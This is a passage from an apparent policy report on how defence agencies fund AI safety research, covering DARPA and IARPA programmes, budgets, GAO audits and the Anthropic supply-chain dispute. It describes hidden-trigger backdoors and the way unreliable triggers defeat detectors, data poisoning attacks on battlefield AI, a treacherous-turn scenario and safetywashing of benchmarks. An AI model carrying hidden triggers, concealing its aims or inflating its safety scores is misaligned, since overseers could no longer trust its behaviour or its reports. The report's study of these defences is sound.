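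The European Union funds military research through the European Defence Fund, which has roughly €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, and in 2025 it created a €150 billion programme of defence loans. Both cover AI as one technology among many. Member states run most European procurement themselves and define AI in different ways, so any European total would have the same problems as the American ones, but across 27 countries' budgets.

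### Applying the proportional test

For the new money to favor safety, safety's share of it has to exceed safety's share of existing AI spending. That existing share is uncertain because nobody keeps audited accounts of safety research. In 2025 the writer Stephen McAleese counted roughly 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety. If that number has since grown by a fifth, and each researcher costs $700,000 a year including computing, the total is about $0.5 billion a year. Including companies' work on robustness, monitoring and misuse might bring it to $3 billion, but that figure is little better than a guess.

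The estimate of capability spending depends just as much on definitions. One possible measure is the $740 billion of investment, which includes data centres that will mostly serve customers. A narrower measure would count only research and the training of new models. The $100 billion assumed here for these is probably about right. The test then gives four thresholds.

| Safety research ($ billion) | Capabilities ($ billion) | Share that safety must exceed | Safety money needed out of $102.5 billion | Safety money needed out of $3 billion |
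|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 740 | 0.07% | $69 million | $2 million |
| 3 | 740 | 0.4% | $414 million | $12 million |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.5% | $510 million | $15 million |
| 3 | 100 | 2.9% | $3.0 billion | $87 million |

The fourth column is for the full request, and the last is for the $3 billion that Senate appropriators added for DAWG. A count of publications offers a partial check. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2 percent of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, broadly defined. That is close to the highest threshold, which is also based on a broad definition of safety and a narrow one of capabilities.

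The published descriptions identify no safety research. A generous estimate would assume that a tenth of the money for collaborative autonomy paid for tests that count as safety research, and that officials reserved 1 percent of the new computing for safety experiments. Safety would then receive $910 million of the $102.5 billion, or 0.9 percent, which is enough to meet the threshold in three of the four versions of the test. A tenth of that amount would meet only the first. A reasonable range for the safety share is therefore zero to 0.9 percent, compared with thresholds of 0.07 to 2.9 percent.

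The lower half of that range is more likely. Trials of drone software mostly test reliability, meaning whether the drones complete their missions, and the January strategy rewards speed. The computing will probably not arrive on the planned scale, so nobody can reserve a part of it. On present evidence, the new money would probably make capabilities grow faster than safety in proportional terms too, except perhaps by the first measure, where the threshold is very low. Capabilities would certainly grow more in absolute terms, because even the impossible upper limit of 6.7 percent would leave more than nine-tenths of the money for other purposes.

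However, the sums needed to change the proportional result are small by military standards. The aircraft part of HACMS, the programme that protected a helicopter from hackers, cost about $4 million a year. Safety research could pass the first version of the test on the Senate's $3 billion with half as much, about $2 million a year. Safety would need between $11 million and $64 million of the $2.2 billion requested for research on AI methods, which is best compared with the narrower measure of capabilities. A few research programmes of ordinary size would add up to that, if they really study safety and the money is new.

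## Defence research programmes on trustworthy AI

Since 2016, two American agencies have run at least eight research programmes on AI that people can understand, predict or defend. DARPA, which paid for the hacker-resistant helicopter, has run seven of them, and IARPA, the intelligence services' research agency, ran the eighth. DARPA seldom announces a programme's total cost, so prizes and single contracts are often the best guide to a programme's size.

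### Explaining and checking learned systems

DARPA launched its Explainable AI programme in 2016, when deep learning was producing accurate answers that nobody could explain. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), the programme aimed to make models easier to explain without losing accuracy. Press reports put its budget at roughly $70 million. By 2021, about 12,700 people had taken part in its experiments. They preferred systems that provided explanations, but the explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter.

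A more critical paper by a team from one of the contractors, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), reported that many agents trained by trial and error scored well but were extremely brittle. It also reported that people formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how an AI worked and often kept them. An officer who receives explanations may therefore rely on a system more without judging it any better.

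Civilian researchers adopted the programme's name for the field. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that the term became popular after DARPA published its paper. But LIME, one of the most widely used explanation methods, appeared before DARPA's teams began work, so the programme enlarged an existing field.

The Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017, dealt with vehicles and aircraft that contain learned components. Boeing supplied one test case, a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft by estimating its distance from the centre line using camera images. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) used a simulator to search for the most likely series of small image disturbances that would make the aircraft fail. They found such series and traced the failures to a cause engineers could understand. The method is good at finding failures, but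 it cannot show that none remain. University groups have continued to use Boeing's network as a test problem.

### Deceptive inputs and hidden triggers

DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) ran from 2019 to 2024. It dealt with inputs designed to fool a model, such as a printed patch that makes it misidentify a vehicle. Levine and Feizi (2020), whose work GARD helped to fund, built a classifier for 32-by-32-pixel images. For about 58 percent of the images, they could prove that the classifier was right and that no change to any one 5-by-5-pixel square would alter its answer. The best earlier method achieved this for 30 percent. GARD also supported IBM's open-source toolbox for testing models against attacks, which civilian developers use. DARPA passed some of the programme's results to the Pentagon's AI office.

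IARPA's TrojAI, which began work in 2020, was a programme to detect sabotage inside AI models. An attacker who can tamper with training can make a model behave normally until a secret trigger appears, such as a certain phrase or a sticker on a sign. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to find such models. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, is fast but works less well as models grow. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour, takes more computing but succeeded more often.

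The teams scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a sabotaged model as more suspicious than a clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In a 2024 round with language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0 when the triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. The testers then ran the detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and at least one of the four scored about 0.5. An attacker could exploit this weakness, because a trigger that works half the time is still useful against a system with thousands of users.

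False alarms were a persistent problem too. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that trigger sabotage detectors. Suppose one model in 1,000 is sabotaged, and a detector catches 95 percent of sabotaged models but also flags 5 percent of clean ones. It will flag about 50 clean models for every sabotaged one.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a hidden trigger with certainty, and they call large language models an unsolved "security crisis". The programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, so it excluded all the leading models. IARPA published the programme's datasets, and NIST ran a public leaderboard, but outside researchers took part less than the organisers had hoped.

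### Attacking battlefield AI

SABER tests whether such attacks work in the field. DARPA points out that researchers had mostly demonstrated them in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could look inside the model. In the programme's exercises, which will each last at least seven days, a team will attack a self-driving ground vehicle and a drone. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for the work in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

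SABER is narrower in scope than its full name suggests. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the programme aims to assess vulnerabilities and "is not interested in defense". Its scope includes ways to attack an enemy's AI drones. The attackers will give feedback to the people who run the vehicles, but the programme does not cover making those vehicles more robust. SABER also excludes generative models, the kind that the Pentagon has put on its classified networks. Its main product, a toolkit for attacking AI, could lead to safer systems if other offices pay to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

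### AI that repairs software

The AI Cyber Challenge, held from 2023 to 2025, used AI to secure ordinary software. Teams built systems that find and fix flaws in open-source programs without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final and received $2 million each (DARPA, 2024). DARPA offered another $8.5 million in the final (DARPA, 2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each contributed $350,000 in credits for their models, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025).

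The finalists found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. By DARPA's count of 70 planted flaws, they found 77 percent, up from 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts 63, perhaps because it leaves out five projects that did not affect the scores. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 a task, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

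Zhang and colleagues found that the stability of the teams' systems accounted for most of the gap in scores. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80 percent more than the runner-up. The second- and third-placed systems stalled partway through the contest, probably because one project filled their disks.

The scoring rules also show how a military buyer can direct capabilities towards protection. An AI that finds software flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders. DARPA gave up to six points for repairing a flaw and only two for proving that one existed, and it deducted points for inaccurate submissions. The multitask model predicts that contractors will work on whatever the buyer measures, which in this case was repairs.

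Uptake of the contest's results has been good. DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source, then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to use them on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found 83 more vulnerabilities by March 2026. Researchers have also reused the contest's flaws as test problems, for example in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026).

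### Mathematical guarantees

DARPA's call for proposals on Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) states that methods for guaranteeing what an AI system can and cannot do "do not currently exist". Patrick Shafto, who runs the programme, writes in *Keynote #1* that evaluation relies almost entirely on trials, with "essentially no way to guarantee" how a model will perform in use.

If a model answers 1,000 test questions without a mistake, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 0.3 percent, but only for questions drawn from the same pool. If the army's questions come from a different pool, the guarantee no longer applies. AIQ pays mathematicians to find out when results carry over from one pool to another. The software firm Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to build and run AIQ's tests, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025).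 After one year, Shafto was still describing promising directions rather than finished guarantees.

CLARA, the newest programme, combines machine learning with older AI that reasons from written rules. A rule-based system's answers are easy to check because it can print a proof of each one, but its rules cover only what somebody has written down. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) sets targets for the two years of work. Every answer must come with an automatic proof that people can follow, and the system must make no more errors than the best existing one.

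The main difficulty is computing time. A program needs about 2<sup>600</sup> numbers to give the probability of every combination of 600 true-or-false statements, which is more than anybody could ever store. It needs only 60 × 2<sup>10</sup>, or 61,440, if the statements fall into 60 groups of ten and the groups really are independent of each other.

Grosof gives the example of a targeting system with a built-in rule against striking too close to a school bus. A proof would show that the system had applied the rule correctly to the objects as it had classified them. The proof would still be valid if a learned component had mistaken the bus for a lorry. The civilian uses DARPA envisages include medicine and finance, but the programme, which DARPA (2026) planned to start on June 22, is too new for any uptake.

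### What the programmes leave out

| Programme | Launched | State in late 2026 | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 2016 | Ended | Assurance |
| Assured Autonomy | 2017 | Ended | Reliability and assurance |
| GARD | 2019 | Ended | Robustness |
| TrojAI | 2019 | Ended | Robustness, with some overlap with safety research |
| AI Cyber Challenge | 2023 | Ended; follow-up prizes closed in March | Capabilities, used for defence |
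| AIQ | 2024 | Under way | Reliability and assurance |
| SABER | 2025 | Under way | Testing of robustness, and attack capabilities |
| CLARA | 2026 | First year of work planned | Assurance and capabilities |

Most of this work concerns whether a system does what its owner expects, including under attack. None of the eight programmes was mainly about AI that deceives its makers, resists correction or becomes too capable for people to supervise.

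Of these programmes, TrojAI came closest to studying how to detect hidden goals. A model with a hidden trigger and a model with a hidden goal both pass ordinary tests and misbehave later, so the same detectors might help with both. But in TrojAI the testers planted the trigger and knew what it was, whereas a model that develops a bad goal by itself may have no single trigger to look for. Reese and colleagues leave to future research the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it can gain from misbehaving. They say other DARPA and IARPA programmes are expected to continue the work, but do not name them.

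Two DARPA programmes are also partial exceptions. In the Moment, begun in 2022, studies whether people will delegate medical triage to an algorithm whose choices resemble those of a human they trust. ASIMOV, begun in 2024, develops ways to measure whether autonomous weapons could follow ethical norms. Both address which goals a system should pursue, a question that the 2026 presidential memorandum leaves out. DARPA also helped fund an influential 2016 alignment paper from Berkeley on machines that learn a person's goals by cooperating with them, though the money came from a programme on scientific discovery. Secret projects may exist too, such as the classified safety measures that Tucker reported.

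Britain opened a Laboratory for AI Security Research in 2024 with about £8 million of public money and help from its defence laboratory. The new laboratory's subject is also security against attackers.

### What the Pentagon asks researchers for

A list of well-known programmes could miss safety work elsewhere in the Pentagon. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman examined the Pentagon's calls for research proposals more broadly in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024). They downloaded 46,175 calls from the US government's grants website and kept 7,187 documents from the Department of Defense, dated 2007 to 2023. They used software to search the documents and group them by topic, then read a selection closely.

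They found a recurring pattern that they call "one small problem". In a call for proposals, officials praise a technique, admit that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and offer money to close the gap. In a 2021 call, for example, officials described the dramatic success of reinforcement learning at chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems. Officials also changed their opinion of deep learning. In a 2018 call they complained of its "crippling fragility", and several calls banned it. By about 2020 officials were treating its military use as inevitable, though they still listed many of the same faults.

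This pattern helps to explain why so much defence money goes to reliability and robustness. Fragility is an obstacle to using AI in war, so officials pay to remove it. A 2022 call for proposals described trust as the key to the department's success in adopting autonomous systems. Officials have much less reason to fund research on dangers that do not delay adoption, such as a model that performs well but hides its aims.

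The study is a limited measure of spending. Widder and colleagues did not count how many calls concerned safety, and a call shows what officials wanted but not whether they paid for it. The three are also open critics of military research. According to budget figures they cite, basic and applied research together received less than 10 percent of the Pentagon's research and development money in 2022, and basic research got about a third as much as applied. Basic research, which would include most work on unfamiliar dangers, therefore received less than 2.5 percent.

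### Who pays for safety research, and who would take military money

Counts of AI safety papers usually sort them by country or institution, seldom by funder. The Emerging Technology Observatory's count places Carnegie Mellon University among the leading producers, and Widder and colleagues report that the Pentagon provides 42 percent of that university's research funding. Military money has therefore probably paid for some safety papers, though the university-wide figure does not show how many. For work aimed specifically at risks from advanced AI, McAleese's tally lists the charity Open Philanthropy as the largest funder in 2023, with spending of about $46 million.

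AI researchers' attitudes to military work depend strongly on the project. Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. About 58 percent strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 percent strongly opposed them working on military logistics. Respondents had little trust in national militaries to manage AI in the public interest. About two-thirds wanted AI safety to be given higher priority.

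A CSET survey of 160 American AI professionals in industry, published in 2020, found that 38 percent felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded projects and 39 percent were neutral. The sample was small, and both surveys took place in 2019, before the war in Ukraine and before AI companies began selling their main models to the military. The surveys suggest that a defence ministry could recruit for safety research, but would lose some candidates who would do the same work for a civilian agency.

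### Does safety research mostly raise capabilities?

If research on trustworthy AI mainly makes systems more powerful, even a generous safety budget would speed up capabilities. Ren and colleagues tested a version of this objection in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave many language models ordinary ability tests and combined each model's results into one capability score. They checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

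Scores on a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. A company could therefore raise its score by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The correlation was only about 0.2 for one measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It was strongly negative for safety scores based on knowledge useful in making weapons, because more capable models had more of that knowledge. More capable models were also no better at resisting deliberate attempts to make them break their rules.

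By this measure, the objection is weakest for GARD and TrojAI, because making models larger does not by itself secure them against determined attackers. It is stronger for CLARA, whose contractors must match or beat the best existing systems, and plainly true of the AI Cyber Challenge, which aimed to produce a new capability.

However, a correlation between test scores does not show what a particular research grant achieves. A method that makes models more truthful could prevent harm even if larger models also tend to be more truthful. Whether work on that method counts as safety research depends on how broadly one defines the field.

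*Off Target* argues that research that earns commanders' trust can increase an army's use of AI, even if it doesn't improve the model's general ability. Benchmarks don't measure this effect. Whether the increased use makes people safer depends on whether the system deserves the extra trust.

### Should defence ministries fund alignment research?

The case for defence ministries funding AI safety research directly starts with companies' weak incentives to fund it themselves. Money that an AI company spends on safety is often taken from its next model, while a ministry can add funding without asking any company to slow down. The sums needed are also small for an armed force. Ministries have their own reason to want safe AI, because they give it access to weapons and secret networks, where a deceptive model could do more damage than in an office. DARPA has also sometimes funded work with no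 immediate use, as it did under Licklider in the 1960s.

One reply is that safety is hard to add to a finished product, as the history of secure computers suggests. Researchers outside AI companies may be unable to change how the leading models are trained, or even to study them closely. A defence ministry could reduce this problem by requiring access for its researchers in its contracts.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. Participants in SABER's exercises need a security clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication. Clearance rules also exclude much of the field. In 2022 the think tank MacroPolo estimated that only about 37 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States. Secrecy could also hold back researchers who never work for the military, as the wartime patent orders did.

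Competition for researchers could also cancel the benefit. If a ministry moved 60 of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers in McAleese's count to classified projects, the open field would shrink by a tenth. For about the same money, the ministry could expand the field by that much by paying 60 newcomers to publish their work.

How a ministry spends the money therefore matters a great deal. TrojAI shows that even an intelligence agency can publish its data and let a civilian body run the tests. The Air Force results suggest that a broad call would attract better proposals than a narrow one. A ministry that followed both examples would avoid most of the harm from secrecy. It would still have to persuade its officials to pay for research on dangers that have not yet stopped a weapon from working.

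## Policies, audits and contract terms since 2020

A good method for testing AI changes little unless a customer asks suppliers to use it. The Pentagon has written requirements for AI since 2020. The early ones were mostly about safety and human responsibility, but most of those it added in January 2026 are about speed.

### Principles, tasks and a directive

In February 2020 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, adopted five ethical principles: military AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A reliable system must have clearly defined uses, and the defence department has to test its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life. A governable system must let people notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Reliability therefore included safety in 2020, but it does not in the presidential memorandum of 2026.

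Two years later, officials set out 64 tasks for putting the principles into practice, such as developing tools and appointing people to lead the work in each service. They called the programme Responsible AI and promoted it partly as a way to move faster. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit from October 2026, the department expected trustworthy systems to overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption. CNAS likewise describes trust as the limit on military use of AI.

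The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, governs autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human action. It does not ban them, but it requires realistic trials, and designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review and approve most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. The reviews do not cover a language model that recommends targets to an officer, because it is not an autonomous weapon under the directive.

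### Speed as a purchasing criterion

The Department of War (2026) changed direction on January 9 with a strategy in which Hegseth describes military AI as a race. He tells the department's AI office to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Seven lead projects, including one on AI agents for managing battles and another on turning intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", must report monthly on how quickly they deploy. Officials had 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

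Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Much of what protects people from unsafe military AI is department policy rather than law. Officials must also remove obstacles in areas he listed, including test and evaluation, security approvals, contracting and hiring.

| Requirement | Source | Open to waiver, on the strategy's wording |
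|---|---|---|
| Operational trials before full production of a major weapon | Federal law | No |
| Telling Congress about changes to the autonomous weapons directive | Federal law | No |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Department directive | Yes |
| Hazard ratings under MIL-STD-882 | Department standard | Yes |
| The five ethical principles | Secretary's memorandum | Yes |

The legal requirement for operational trials rarely protects users of commercial language models, because the department buys most of these models as software services, not as major weapons.

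In the multitask model, suppliers work on whatever the buyer measures. The strategy measures speed of deployment, length of operational cycles, adoption, usage and effect on missions. Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on the last two, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose money. None of the measures counts accidents, false alarms or attacks on the wrong target, although a careful evaluator could include these under mission effect. Hegseth did order one new test of model behaviour, for "objectivity", by which he means freedom from ideological tuning. The department can evidently make a model's behaviour a condition of sale when its leaders care enough.

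The 30-day rule need not prevent automated testing, since a laboratory can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Trials with people are harder to fit into that time. If ten officers each gave a new model five realistic planning problems a day for 20 working days, they would complete 1,000 trials. Even if the model made no dangerous errors in those trials, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent. At a million uses a month, that rate would produce 3,000 dangerous errors a month.

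Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment also appears in the strategy, where he instructs senior leaders to accept that delay is the greater risk. He does not define alignment, and because the document is largely about bureaucracy, he might have meant agreement among offices rather than the behaviour of AI models. On either reading, officials who must choose between fielding a doubtful system and waiting know that he considers waiting the worse mistake.

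### The president's memorandum

The White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, which President Trump issued on June 5, 2026, gives more weight to testing. It directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay", but also calls for rigorous testing and lists assurance as one of four policy pillars. It rescinds the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum and related guidance, which had prohibited some uses of AI and required risk assessments for others.

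The orders to speed up adoption gave agencies until October 3 to revise their purchasing procedures. Some of the safety-related orders also had deadlines, with an update to the directive on autonomous weapons due September 3, and standard testing methods and a joint strategy on AI risk due October 3. Two White House officials will review the testing methods before publication, and agencies will publish them only "where appropriate", so outside researchers may never see them.

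The memorandum makes research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability a priority but sets no deadline, budget or lead office for it. This research and a planned test range for national security AI both depend on funding from Congress. The published descriptions of the department's large 2027 AI budget request don't mention any such research, so the memorandum has not yet visibly changed what the department asks Congress to fund.

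It is hard to predict how the directive on autonomous weapons will change. Trump wants it reviewed annually because AI capabilities change quickly. Officials could use the reviews to add protections as they learn about new failures, but they could also use them to loosen the rules. Trump also wants the directive to fit a policy that includes both faster adoption and assurance. Either way, a December 2023 law requires the department to report any change to Congress within 30 days.

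### What the auditors found

GAO reviewed progress on the earlier plan. In April 2026, the department's own records listed 29 of the plan's 64 tasks as unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The other 35, or 55 percent, were apparently finished after four years. That percentage is a rough guide because the tasks vary in size. One of the first tasks officials completed was naming people to lead Responsible AI in each part of the department, which is much easier than developing a reliable test.

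The office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that one of the ten was for an AI ethicist, and that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. In August 2025 the department had moved its AI office, whose head previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the official responsible for research and engineering.

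A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During that time, four parts of the department had problems that they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning what others were doing while it set up its own oversight. The council still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

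Some of this neglect predates Hegseth's strategy. The council stopped meeting more than a year before he issued it, and apparently before he took office. Responsible AI seems to have been weak even when the department's leaders endorsed it, perhaps because each service had to find its own staff and resources for the tasks the plan assigned.

In the summer of 2025, GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Nine had set up an oversight body or begun to do so. However, four reported that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, and four had not identified operational risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after it entered service. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where some of the most dangerous uses are likely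 to be. The Air Force complained that suppliers of proprietary models disclosed too little about their data and algorithms.

The ten systems show that the department can have oversight on paper without knowing how a system will perform in use, but they were hand-picked from at least 378, so they cannot show how common these problems are. The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage. In 2023, GAO had also recommended that the department define and identify its AI workforce, which would help it plan how many testers to hire, but by September 2025 the department had provided no update on its 2024 plan for doing so.

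### Fewer independent testers

The armed services run most trials of their own weapons, and an officer whose career depends on a programme has reason to interpret its results favourably. In 1983 Congress therefore created an independent Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in the Pentagon, which approves test plans for major weapons, assesses the results and reports to Congress.

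In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support, which he expected to save more than $300 million a year. He said an internal review had found duplicated work that no law required and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Less than six months earlier, the office had helped produce a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

The trials can continue, so the main loss is independent scrutiny. The office was overseeing about 250 programmes. If it kept them all, each remaining employee would have had more than five to follow instead of fewer than three, without the contractors who had done much of the technical work. The office could cope only by dropping programmes or examining them less closely. The effect on AI safety is hard to measure, because a flaw that nobody looked for goes unrecorded until it causes an accident.

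The June memorandum's testing methods could make specialists more productive, but they would not make up for having half as many people to do the work. A specialist still has to decide which conditions a drone might meet that its maker did not anticipate, and the services must then find the time and equipment to test the drone in them.

### The dispute with Anthropic

AI companies usually sell access to their models under terms that forbid certain uses. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

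In a public statement that day, Amodei argued that the leading models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though later ones might be. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research into making the models more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. If so, the department passed up the kind of research that Trump would make a priority in June.

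The department argued that the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how to use software within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, pointed out that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote kill switch.

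On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk under two laws. Three days later, while American forces were using it in the war with Iran, the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Michael told reporters that by September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company made it, and that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. He also praised xAI's Grok for being faster. Michael was defending his own decision, but his point about relying on one supplier is sound.

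Anthropic challenged both designations, and the law required two different courts to hear the cases.

| | Federal district court, Northern California | Appeals court, District of Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | August 27 | September 25, by two votes to one |
| Law | A narrower law on military supply chains | A broader procurement security law of 2018 |
| Finding on the risk | No good reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage Claude | Ample support for a risk, whatever Anthropic's motives |
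| Finding on free speech | Unconstitutional retaliation for criticism | Exclusion for refusing a contract term, not for speech |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The rulings conflict on free speech, but they differ partly because the courts applied different laws. The appeals judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for a trade association of technology companies, nevertheless describes the rulings as opposites.

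The main legal disagreement in the appeals court was over the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its use. Anthropic argued that the whole list concerns hostile acts. The majority decided that manipulating a product can simply mean controlling it, so the company's good intentions were irrelevant. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that Congress had deceptive sabotage in mind, not a contractor openly enforcing its contract. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

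This reasoning matters for safety because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour, including what it refuses to do, when it trains each new version. The majority treated that influence as part of the risk, since the department cannot keep using old versions forever. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the court found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Every company that trains a leading model has the same kind of influence, so one that wants to keep military customers has a reason to train its models to refuse less, even where a refusal would have prevented harm.

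The June memorandum applies the department's position to all suppliers. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change a system that soldiers depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The approval requirement protects soldiers from losing a planning tool in the middle of an operation, but it can also delay corrections. If a developer discovers that its model confuses two map coordinate systems and sends strikes to the wrong place, waiting an hour for approval may do little harm, but a three-week wait would keep the faulty model in use unless its operators switched it off.

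The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, among those who filed briefs for Anthropic. This fits the surveys in which AI researchers' willingness to do military work depended heavily on the project. If the department penalises companies for limiting how their AI is used, it may find it harder to recruit the people it needs to make AI trustworthy.

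On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). At the start of December, the designation under the 2018 law still stood.

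### Who should set the limits

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within days of Anthropic's refusal. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but the contract wording it published bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not weaken this limit. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, pointed out that the published wording gives OpenAI no independent right to forbid a lawful use.

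Tillipman argues more broadly, of both companies, that contracts are a poor way to govern military AI because suppliers and agencies negotiate them privately and the public has no say. Contract limits also cover only one supplier's product, so Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare stopped applying to the department's classified work as soon as that work moved to other models. A law would bind every supplier and every defence secretary, but Congress has mostly asked for reports instead of setting limits.

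Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute are more critical of the developers in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that in fields such as nuclear power and defence, authorities decide in advance how much risk is tolerable, and suppliers have to show that their systems stay below that level. AI companies instead talk about alignment and run tests that they design and score themselves. In their view, governments that fear losing a race then accept these tests in place of the evidence those older fields require.

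MIL-STD-882 is the system safety standard that grew out of the missile accidents. When software could cause deaths without anyone having time to intervene, the current version calls for analysis of the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as thorough safety tests. A large language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, so reading its code reveals little about what it will do. A buyer can keep such a model out of the most dangerous roles or accept weaker evidence of safety, and the 30-day rule makes the second option more tempting.

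Khlaaf and Myers West are probably right about the difference in standards, but developers are not the only cause. Officials were already waiving strong computer security requirements in the 1980s. In the Anthropic dispute, the developer wanted the tighter limit and the department wanted it removed. Khlaaf and Myers West could fairly reply that a company deciding for itself when its product is reliable enough is part of the problem they describe, though that is an objection to how the limit was set rather than to the limit itself.

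### Does slow review cost lives?

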